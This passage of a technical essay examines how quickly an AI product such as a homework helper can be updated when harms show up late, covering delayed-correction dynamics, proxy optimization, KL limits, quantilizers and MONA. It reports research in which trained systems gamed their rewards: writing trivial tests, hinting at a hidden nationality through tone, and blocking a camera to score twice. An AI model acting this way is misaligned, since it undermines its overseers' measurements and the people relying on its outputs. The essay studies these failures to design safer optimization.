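A company needs to see enough cases of a harm before it can respond. Suppose 5% of pupils normally fail algebra and the helper raises this to 5.5%. The textbook formula from earlier, 16/*d*², still applies, but the rule of three doesn't, because pupils also fail without the helper. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, one standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.223 here. The rise of 0.005 is therefore 0.0224 standard deviations, and the company needs about 32,000 pupils in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Among the 32,000 using the helper, about 160 would fail because of it.

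If the company can enroll 4,000 pupils a week and keeps half of them on the old version, it fills both groups in 16 weeks. The last pupils to join reach 26 weeks of use in week 42. If the company then needs six weeks to rule out other causes and four to undo the updates, the latency is 52 weeks, and it will have released 52 updates by then.

It also depends on how small a harm the company wants to catch. The table keeps the tolerance at ten updates.

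| Rise in failures to detect | Pupils per group | Weeks to enroll them | Latency *L* in weeks | Fastest allowed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,300 | 4 | 40 | One update every 4 weeks |
| 5% to 5.5% | 32,000 | 16 | 52 | One every 5.2 weeks |
| 5% to 5.25% | 125,000 | 62 | 98 | One every 9.8 weeks |

A company that quotes a short latency may therefore just be ignoring small harms. For a product with five million users, the half-percentage-point rise in the middle row means 25,000 extra failures.

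### When the number of users is growing

So far the limit has covered how much the product changes, but the number of people using it can change even faster. If the number of users doubles every three months and the latency is 12 months, it doubles four times before the company acts on what happened to its first users. A company that started with 50,000 pupils would by then have 2⁴ = 16 times as many, or 800,000.

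Over a latency of *L*, the number of users grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. If *d* is three months, shortening the latency by three months would halve the number of people exposed. Each additional month of delay in the investigation therefore exposes more people than the month before.

The number of people the company is willing to expose limits how fast it can grow. If it starts with 50,000 pupils and is willing to expose 200,000 before the first results arrive, it can double twice in a year, or once every six months.

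Growth does help a company fill its comparison groups sooner, but the comparison needs only 64,000 pupils. Users beyond that number add a lot of exposure and very little information. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) reach a similar rule by a different method. They prove that a cap on how fast a technology may scale, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee in their model.

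### Correcting with old information

A company can also cause trouble by trying to repair the harm. Let *x*(*t*) be how much more of the work the helper does at time *t* than is best for learning. The company knows only what *x* was *τ* weeks ago, and it corrects in proportion to that old value:

*x*′(*t*) = −*K* *x*(*t* − *τ*).

*K*, the strength of the correction, is the fraction of the observed excess that the company removes each week. Suppose the excess has just reached zero. The company's latest results are 26 weeks old and still show an excess, so it keeps correcting, and the helper ends up doing too little. The results show this 26 weeks later, and the company begins to overcorrect in the other direction.

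*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how the outcome depends on the delay, with time scaled so that *K* is 1. *Delayed Dynamics with Transient Resonating Oscillations* (2022) gives the same thresholds for any strength of correction. The last column of the table applies them to a delay of 26 weeks.

| *Kτ* | What happens to the excess | Correction per week if *τ* = 26 |
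|---|---|---|
| At most 1/*e* (0.37) | It shrinks to zero without overshooting | Up to 1.4% |
| Between 1/*e* and π/2 (1.57) | It swings back and forth, but the swings die out | 1.4% to 6.0% |
| Exactly π/2 | It can swing forever at the same size | 6.0% |
| Above π/2 | The swings grow | More than 6.0% |

Both thresholds come from substituting a trial solution into the equation. A steady decline, *x* = *e*^(−*λt*), satisfies it only if *K* = *λe*^(−*λτ*), so *K* can be at most 1/(*eτ*). A swing of constant size, *x* = cos *ωt*, satisfies it when *ωτ* = π/2 and *K* = *ω*, which gives *Kτ* = π/2. Each full swing then lasts 4*τ*, or two years for the homework helper.

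These thresholds do not limit the speed of the original optimizer, so a company could release updates very slowly and still overcorrect when it learned of a harm. Suppose the weekly updates continue to push *x* up by *v* while the company corrects. The excess settles where the push and the correction balance, at *x* = *v*/*K*. If the company keeps *K* at or below 1/(*eτ*) to avoid overshooting, the excess settles at *evτ* or more, which is at least 2.7 times the unverified change in the basic limit. If the company tolerates an excess of ten updates and the delay is 26 weeks, it can release only about one update every seven weeks.

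The company overshoots because it corrects repeatedly before seeing the effect of its earlier corrections. It can do better by stopping its updates, making one full correction, and waiting 26 weeks for the result before correcting again.

The equation describes the easiest possible case, in which the company knows what to adjust and in which direction, and the delay is constant. Haskovec also considers delays that vary. If they follow an exponential distribution, the company avoids overshooting only when *K* times the average delay is at most 1/4, but the swings never grow, even above that limit.

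### Why an incomplete proxy eventually does harm

The basic limit assumes only that an update might cause harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why optimization should be expected to reach harmful changes if it goes on long enough. In the paper's model, a person uses a robot, meaning any AI system, to change the world. The person's utility *U* increases with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The person can't specify everything that matters, so the proxy that the robot optimizes includes only some of the attributes.

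Their example is a recommender system whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention. The designers leave diversity and wellbeing out of the proxy because they are harder to measure. The table shows what can happen from one possible starting point if no attribute can fall below zero.

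| State of the feed | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and wellbeing | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 each | 6 each | 6 | 18 |
| Best possible | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| No better than the start | 6.7 each | 2.3 each | 13.4 | 18 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement were low. Later it does harm, and the proxy score rises throughout.

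If the robot settles in one state, every attribute missing from the proxy will have fallen to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the proxy counts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then give a condition under which this must be bad. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse. They prove that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy can push utility below any chosen level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

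### When regular updates to the proxy prevent the harm

In the table, the designers could have stopped at the best state or changed the proxy there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when such interventions are certain to help. At regular intervals of length *δ*, the person looks at the world and either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy. To choose the proxy, the person ranks the attributes by sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute:

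sensitivity = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the amount of attribute *i* and *C* measures the use of resources. In the recommender example this equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ), so the scarcest attributes rank highest. At the start these are revenue and engagement, and once they pass 5 they are diversity and wellbeing. The new proxy contains only the top-ranked attributes and scores them by their true utility, with everything else held at its current level.

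Besides the compactness condition, the model assumes that utility and resource use are smooth functions, with diminishing returns and rising costs. Each round of optimization then makes the person better off if:

- the attributes in the proxy have strictly higher sensitivities than all the others;
- the robot is "efficient", meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as this helps the proxy, and wastes nothing;
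- the robot moves more slowly than some speed *ε*, and every state within a distance *εδ* lies in the neighborhood where a higher proxy score guarantees higher utility.

Such a neighborhood always exists when the other conditions hold. For short enough moves, the gain from moving towards scarcer attributes is larger than the error from ignoring everything else, because the gain is proportional to the distance moved and the error grows with the square of the distance.

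If *r* is the radius of that neighborhood, the speed limit is *r*/*δ*. This has the same form as *D*/*L*, with *r* as a tolerance set by the shape of the person's utility. But in the model the person sees the current state of the world at every check. If the information arrived *L* weeks late, the person would be choosing a proxy for a state the robot left *L* weeks ago. The distance the robot traveled in that time would presumably have to fit inside the neighborhood too, so the limit would be closer to *r*/(*δ* + *L*), though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not analyze this case.

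Without the efficiency requirement, the robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately. A company can't assume its updates are efficient, because real updates can have side effects that help nobody, such as bugs.

### Neth's critique

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the overall picture but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. In one way it is too weak. The theorem shows that utility would fall if an unmentioned attribute could drop low enough, but in reality the attribute might not be able to drop that far. In the recommender example, suppose all four attributes had started at 3, for a utility of 12. The highest proxy score would still give a utility of 14.1, so even fully optimizing the incomplete proxy would have been an improvement.

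Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that any possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. When both hold, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. The condition is easier to apply than compactness because it requires only a comparison with the present. For the homework helper, it holds if no improvement in ratings could make up for pupils learning no algebra. Like the original theorem, it describes only where optimization ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

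Neth's objection to updating the proxy is more damaging. Someone who could do it would hardly need a proxy, because they would have to measure every attribute, in case the next proxy needs it, and know how much each one contributes to true utility.

A less demanding strategy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to optimize the best available proxy and stop when things start getting worse. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. Neth points out that people may not know this if the effects are delayed, and may not be able to tell why utility is falling. The homework company has both problems. The limit *D*/*L* deals with the delay by keeping the damage tolerable until the company can see that it should stop. The company still has to work out the cause separately.

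### Mathematics of learning from delayed feedback

Computer scientists study a related problem in which an algorithm makes a long series of decisions and learns the loss from each one only later. They usually measure the algorithm's regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

In *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) show that learning from delayed feedback can be treated as learning with a penalty for every move, proportional to the number of results still missing. An algorithm with 26 results outstanding should therefore move less than one with two. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) also turns delay into a penalty for moving. Both papers support the idea that a learner should move less while it is waiting for results, though neither sets a limit like *D*/*L*.

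Qiu and colleagues prove a regret bound that grows with the square root of the sum of *T*, the number of decisions, and the total delay. If feedback on each weekly decision arrives 26 weeks late, that sum is 27*T*, compared with *T* when feedback is immediate. By this bound, the algorithm may need 27 times as many weeks to reach the same average regret.

In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study a learner that has a trusted baseline, such as a standard medical treatment. Their algorithm mostly follows the baseline and gives its own choices a small weight. It increases that weight only when the results received so far show that the baseline is worse by a clear margin. Losses not yet seen, which Hu and colleagues call a "hidden debt", could overturn this conclusion, so they widen the margin by an amount that grows with the square root of the total delay.

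The total delay isn't known in advance, so the algorithm starts with a low estimate. When the total observed delay exceeds that estimate, the algorithm restarts with a new one, twice the observed total. Assuming the worst possible delay from the start would make the margin so wide that the guarantee would be worthless. Hu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's extra loss compared with the baseline stays nearly constant, and that no algorithm with this kind of safety can do much better against the best choice. However, the baseline must sometimes try every option, which is unacceptable if one of them could kill someone.

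Another approach keeps the average loss near a target. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, study systems that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses, and adjust the size of the set according to past losses. With delayed losses, the long-run average can miss its target by up to

(*d* + 1)/*T*,

where *d* is the longest delay, plus a term that also shrinks as *T* grows. For weekly decisions and a delay of 26 weeks, this part of the gap can be 52 percentage points after one year and 5 points after ten years. Making more decisions a week does not help, because a delay of 26 weeks then spans more decisions too. What counts is how long the system has been running compared with the delay.

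Wang and Simeone also show that a system doesn't have to follow up every case. If it chooses at random which cases to track and adjusts for those it skips, the number it must track at once grows only with the logarithm of *T*/*d*. Their guarantee requires a known upper limit on the delay.

All of these results concern totals or averages over a long period, so they allow a terrible first year if later years make up for it. Better later years don't help the pupils who used the helper in that first year. The results also assume that the algorithm can match each loss it receives to the decision that caused it.

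### Harms with no known latency

The limit *v* ≤ *D*/*L* falls to zero if *L* could be arbitrarily long, so a rule to wait for the slowest signal would forbid all change. This is a weakness because some harms may take thirty years to appear, and some may appear only in the users' children, as with DES.

Freezing the homework helper would not even make people safe, because its current version is too new for anyone to know its thirty-year effects either. A freeze would commit pupils to that one unverified version and prevent any repairs it needs.

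A better rule sets a separate tolerance for each kind of harm. Suppose each update has a probability *p* of causing a particular harm of size *h*. The expected unverified harm is then *v* × *L* × *p* × *h*. If people will accept at most *B* of it, the tolerance is *D* = *B*/(*ph*), and the speed limit is again *D*/*L*. The table uses invented figures for the homework helper, with *B* = 0.1 and every harm converted into standard deviations of skill.

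| Possible harm | *p* | *h* | Tolerance *D* | Latency *L* | Fastest allowed pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1 | 0.01 | 10 updates | 1 week | 10 updates a week |
| Loss of algebra skill | 1 | 0.01 | 10 updates | 52 weeks | One every 5.2 weeks |
| Giving up mathematics later | 0.05 | 0.02 | 100 updates | 5 years | One every 2.6 weeks |

The company has to follow the strictest limit, the one for algebra skill, even though its signal arrives four years before the slowest one. The slowest signal sets the pace only when the harm it would reveal is likely or serious enough.

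The tolerance should also depend on whether the harm can be reversed. Pupils can relearn algebra with some practice, so a moderate loss is acceptable if the company finds it within a year. For death or permanent injury, an average is the wrong measure, because a benefit to other people does not compensate the victim. A cap on the number of people exposed makes more sense for these harms, however slowly the product changes.

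Plausibility should depend on evidence, such as a known mechanism, an early warning sign or the history of similar products. DES was a synthetic hormone that could act on a developing fetus, so harm appearing in adulthood was much more plausible than it would be for a new button color in a homework app. The tolerance for DES should therefore have been very low even before anyone had seen a case of cancer.

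When a company doesn't know how long a plausible harm would take to appear, it can start with the delays seen for harms from similar products and lengthen its estimate whenever a harm appears later than expected, much as the algorithm of Hu and colleagues does. But past records underestimate these delays because they omit the slowest harms, so starting with a low estimate is reasonable only when the damage can be undone.

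Somebody still has to choose *B*, estimate *p* and decide how big a change counts as one update. The company benefits from a low estimate of *p*, while an opponent can name any number of conceivable harms and demand a wait for each. Halving *p* doubles the permitted speed, so whether a harm has a 5% or a 10% chance matters as much as whether it takes five or ten years to appear. Historical records can help settle how long a harm takes to appear, but for a new kind of product there may be very little evidence about *p*.

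## Limiting how far an optimizer moves between checks

The speed limit from the last section counts updates, but one update can change a product far more than another, so a company also needs to limit how much its product can change before the next check. It can do this with a mild optimizer, which is built to stop short of the highest proxy score it could reach. Most mild optimizers start from a reference policy. A policy gives the probability of each action a system might take, and the reference policy is an earlier, trusted one from which the optimizer may depart only by a limited amount.

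The table shows an invented reference policy for the homework helper, with late harm in arbitrary units of lost skill.

| Reply to a pupil | Share of replies | Rating | Late harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 40% | 5 | 0 |
| Similar problem, worked through | 30% | 6 | 1 |
| First half of the solution | 20% | 7 | 2 |
| Full solution | 8% | 8 | 5 |
| Full solution, plus "you'll never need this" | 2% | 9 | 20 |

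This helper's replies average a rating of 6.0 and 1.5 units of harm. A helper that maximized ratings would always give the last reply, which gets a rating of 9 and does 20 units of harm.

The simplest alternative is satisficing, which means accepting any option whose proxy score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the helper could give any of the last three replies. It doesn't have to search for the highest-rated reply but may still choose it, so satisficing guarantees a minimum score but doesn't limit harm. *New paper* (2015), a research summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the related objection that an AI system might meet its threshold by building a maximizer, since that would work very well.

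### Measuring distance from a reference policy

Developers usually measure how far a new policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*x*) log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)).

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero if the policies are identical. If the helper goes from giving full solutions in 10% of its replies to 50%, and nothing else about it changes, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.

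In RLHF, developers commonly train the model to maximize

(expected reward) − *β* × KL(π‖π₀),

where *β* sets how much each unit of divergence costs. They may also adjust *β* during training to keep the divergence near a target. A limit on the divergence does provide a guarantee. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of *K* can change the probability of any event by at most √(*K*/2). A divergence of 0.02 can therefore make a harmful reply at most 10 percentage points more common.

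### Gains that reverse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model is optimized away from its starting point. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against these imitations, and tracked both the imitation scores and the gold scores.

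The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data (this *β* is not the penalty above). By this formula, the score peaks at 1/*e*, or 37%, of the distance at which the whole gain would be gone. A developer who moves three times as far as the best stopping point loses the whole gain and ends up below the starting score. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

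Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the reversal.

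Gao's models were small by current standards, but the problem Gao studied still matters. The November 2026 edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as one of several training stages and says that preference training often still relies on proxy reward models. A newer stage rewards answers that a program can check. This helps with algebra problems, but the program cannot check whether a pupil is learning algebra.

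These experiments also leave out harm that appears late. The researchers could compute the gold score at any time, so they could see the peak as soon as they passed it, but the homework company would pass its peak months before the exam could reveal it.

### When to stop

If a company can't see the peak, it needs another way to decide when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule that uses only the proxy and an estimate of how wrong it could be. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. In this representation, the proxy and the true goal each increase fastest in one direction, and the angle *θ* between these directions measures the proxy's error. At 0°, the proxy and the true goal rank all policies identically.

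Early in training, the optimizer moves almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later, it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to turn. If it moves at an angle *ψ* from the proxy's direction, and the true goal's direction could differ from the proxy's by up to *θ*, the move is certain to help only if *ψ* + *θ* is below 90°. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos *ψ*, so the optimizer should stop when this gain falls below sin *θ* times its highest possible value. If the proxy could be off by 30°, the threshold is half the maximum gain per unit of distance.

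Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule is pessimistic, and following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. It also offers no protection if the company underestimates *θ*. Late signals could improve the estimate, though they would describe an older version of the product.

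*Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity so that further training cannot push it too far.

### Errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence does not always mean a small risk. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as *t* grows, the chance that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than e^(−*kt*) for every *k* > 0. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, without improving true quality.

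To do this, the policy produces outputs with enormous errors slightly more often. If it produces errors above *t* with probability 10/*t*, these errors add about 10 points or more to the average score. The table compares how far the policy must move from its original distribution for a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above *t* was originally 1/*t*², and a light tail, where it was e^(−*t*).

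| Errors above | New probability | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the error has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to exploit it shrinks towards zero as the errors get larger, whereas with a light tail it stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving true quality. They concede that independence probably does not hold in practice.

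In two open reward models, scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high rewards found only small gains, which required a huge KL divergence. The proof also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training might not find them. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

None of this helps much with late harm, because ratings can be capped at 10 while the harm has no limit. If the reference policy gives a disastrous reply once in a million times, another policy could give it once in a hundred times with a KL divergence of only 0.08, as the first row of the table shows. The divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare output becomes 10,000 times more common.

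### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's q-quantilizer, published in 2016, limits how much more common any single output can become. It works as follows:

1. Rank all possible actions by their proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until they account for a share *q* of the reference policy's probability, including only part of the last action if necessary.
3. Choose one of these at random, in the same proportions as the reference policy would.

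For the homework helper with *q* = 0.5, the top half consists of the last three replies in the first table, which make up 30% of the total, plus 20 of the worked problem's 30 percentage points. Each share then doubles, so the helper gives the worked problem 40% of the time, half the solution 40%, the full solution 16% and the worst reply 4%. The average rating rises from 6.0 to 6.8, and the average harm from 1.5 to 2.8. With *q* = 0.1, only the last two replies remain, and the average rating is 8.2 and the average harm 8.

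The expected harm can never exceed 1/*q* times that of the reference policy, and the proof is short. Let *D*(*a*) be the reference policy's probability of action *a*, *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's, and *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 the harm. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by *q*, gives the last action at most that much, and drops the rest. Thus *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action, and

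Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

For *q* = 0.5 the limit in the example is 3, just above the actual 2.8. The proof holds even if no one knows which replies are harmful or by how much. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher proxy score. If a method made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely, all the harm might be in that action.

However, the guarantee requires that the harm *c*(*a*) never be negative, and a low-rated reply that did hidden good could make it negative. Suppose each hint does 10 units of good that ratings miss. The reference policy then does 2.5 units of net good per reply on average, while the quantilizer, which gives no hints, still does 2.8 units of harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a weaker guarantee still holds if the hidden good has a known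 maximum. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the reference policy. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a full optimizer learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the full optimizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task but did somewhat worse on the other two. In theory, quantilizers should have done best in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

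A chatbot developer can approximate a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 100 replies from the reference model and choosing one at random from the ten with the highest scores. Doing this for every message takes a lot of compute, and a writer for the research group Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many connected decisions. If it quantilizes each of 20 replies separately with *q* = 0.5, a particular conversation can become about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. This matters for harms that depend on a whole conversation, such as a slow slide into delusion. Quantilizing whole conversations with the same *q* would keep the factor at 2.

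### Twenty-six rounds without a check

The same multiplication happens over successive updates. Suppose the homework company quantilizes with *q* = 0.5 every week and uses each week's result as the next week's reference policy. The limit on harm doubles each time, so after *k* rounds it is (1/*q*)^*k* times the original harm. In the earlier example, a test could reveal a loss of skill only after 26 weeks. The limit would then be 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times the original harm, which is too high to offer any protection.

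In the example, the damage arrives much sooner:

| Weekly rounds | Average rating | Average late harm | Share of the worst reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 4% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 16% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 32% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 64% |
| 6 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 100% |

After six mild steps, the helper behaves exactly like the maximizer, and the company still has to wait 20 weeks for its first evidence of harm. Engineers use nearly the same procedure when they want a strong optimizer. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) analyzes one such method, the cross-entropy method, which draws a sample of solutions, shifts towards a percentage with the highest scores, and repeats.

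Small KL steps add up in a similar way. For small changes, the square root of the divergence behaves like ordinary distance, so *k* equal steps in the same direction produce *k*² times the divergence of one step. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern during training without a penalty. Suppose the company allows a divergence of 0.01 each week, measured from the previous week's version. By Pinsker's inequality, one step can make a harmful reply at most 7 percentage points more common. After 26 steps in the direction that ratings reward, the total divergence is about 6.8, not the 0.26 obtained by adding the weekly divergences, and the inequality no longer limits how common the harmful reply can become.

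Frequent updates seem to help correct errors that raters can notice. By Gao and colleagues' formula, if a developer covers the same distance in *k* stages and trains a new reward model on fresh ratings at each stage, the final gold score improves in proportion to log *k*. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested this kind of retraining in simulations and found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, although the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. It also found that returning to the original model at the start of each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for improvement. But fresh ratings contain no information about an exam that pupils haven't yet taken, so 26 rounds of them would leave the problem in the table unsolved.

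### Moving the reference policy only after a check

The number of rounds does no harm by itself if the company measures every version against the same reference policy. A company can optimize every day for half a year, and as long as each version is a 0.5-quantilizer of the original policy, its expected harm is at most twice the original's. The reference policy should therefore move forward only when the company has checked the late signals of the version that will replace it. For the homework helper, the procedure would be:

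1. Save an exact copy of the newest version whose late signals the company has checked. This is the reference policy.
2. Decide how much late harm would be bearable, and set *q* to the reference policy's measured harm divided by that amount. If it does 1.5 units of harm and 3 would be bearable, *q* is 0.5.
3. Optimize on ratings as often as desired, but compare every new version with the saved copy, never with last week's version.
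4. Choose one version as the candidate and leave it unchanged until its late signals arrive. The company may undo changes at any time by going back towards the saved copy.
5. If the late harm is acceptable, make the candidate the new reference policy. If not, restore the saved copy.
6. Set *q* again from the newly measured harm, and start over.

Resetting *q* stops the limit from doubling every round. If the candidate turns out to do 2.8 units of harm, *q* becomes 2.8/3, or 0.93, and the next version can barely move. If it does only one unit, *q* falls to 0.33 and the company has more room than before.

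The company should use a cautious estimate of the measured harm, such as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Otherwise, a study that found no harm, perhaps because it was too small, would set *q* to zero and allow unlimited optimization. The company should also keep its older copies, because the first round of quantilizing removed hints completely and a quantilizer cannot bring back a reply that its reference policy no longer gives.

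A company that uses a KL limit instead can follow the same steps, but it has to learn from experience how much harm a given divergence allows. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially at low divergence, while other changes raise the divergence without affecting either score. Reinforcement learning also uses far more divergence than picking the best of several replies, so a limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other.

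### Judging long-run merit in advance

Waiting for late signals is slow, and a system that plans many steps ahead may learn to influence the measurements. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training that never rewards a system for the later consequences of its actions.

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a system to choose the action with the highest total reward from now on. MONA counts only

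(immediate reward) + (overseer's approval),

where the approval is the overseer's estimate, at the time, of how useful the action will be later. A homework helper trained this way might get the pupil's rating plus a teacher's judgment of whether the reply will help the pupil learn. It can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that made sense to the teacher. It gains nothing from an odd early reply that pays off ten replies later for reasons nobody understands.

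Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks built to tempt the system into cheating over several steps:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on hidden, better tests. With MONA it got a lower score in training but did better on the hidden tests.
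- **Loans.** A model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.
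- **Blocks.** A simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the task once it saw a block go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two blocks. With MONA it pushed in one.

The tasks are artificial, and the first two have only two steps. The researchers told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve. In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results hardly changed. So the short horizon seems to have mattered more than the quality of the overseer's feedback, at least in that task.

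MONA's approval has to come from foresight, because basing it on observed outcomes brings the cheating back. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the researchers used the quality of that decision as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to tone. Training a homework helper on exam results would similarly reward any method of raising them, such as drilling pupils on likely questions. Using late signals only to accept or reject a finished version, as in the procedure above, creates much less of this pressure, although a company that tested enough versions would eventually select for the same tricks.

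But overseers can mark down an action only for harms they foresee. No doctor in 1940 would have marked down DES for causing cancer in patients' daughters twenty years later. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say it does not cure sycophancy, since one flattering reply can win approval immediately. So MONA may be most useful for AI agents that carry out long tasks, and much less useful for the chatbot problems seen so far. A company could train with MONA and still wait for late signals before changing its reference policy.

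### Lost performance, bad references and more users

All these methods give up some performance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that at first looked like a blunder. MONA would probably not have learned that move, because a human overseer would not have approved of it. Likewise, a quantilizer rarely uses an excellent reply if the reference policy rarely gives it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient. Giving up performance is easiest to justify when the proxy is poor and a mistake would be hard to undo.

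The reference policy may itself be harmful. A chatbot already trained on quick approval is a poor reference policy for reducing flattery, and a limit of twice its harm may be far too high. In 1950, giving DES to women at risk of miscarriage was accepted medical practice, so a policy that stayed close to what doctors usually did would have kept prescribing it. Checking a reference policy's late signals means comparing it with something else, such as no product at all, and sometimes the optimizer should move away from the reference policy quickly.

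Finally, a limit on how far behavior moves does not limit the number of users. If the harm per pupil doubles while the number of pupils grows sixteenfold, total harm grows 32-fold. Merck never changed the rofecoxib molecule, so in 2004 the drug's distance from the one in the first trials was still zero, but the harm had grown because more than 80 million people took it.

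## Getting late information sooner

A company that finds its speed limit too strict can try to shorten the latency. By the formula *D*/*L*, the homework company could release updates twice as often if it learned of lost skill after 26 weeks instead of 52. But many ways to do this replace the late signal with an estimate, which can be wrong.

### What makes an early measurement valid

A surrogate is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome. Cancer researchers use tumor size to predict survival, and the homework company could use a quiz after four weeks to predict exam results.

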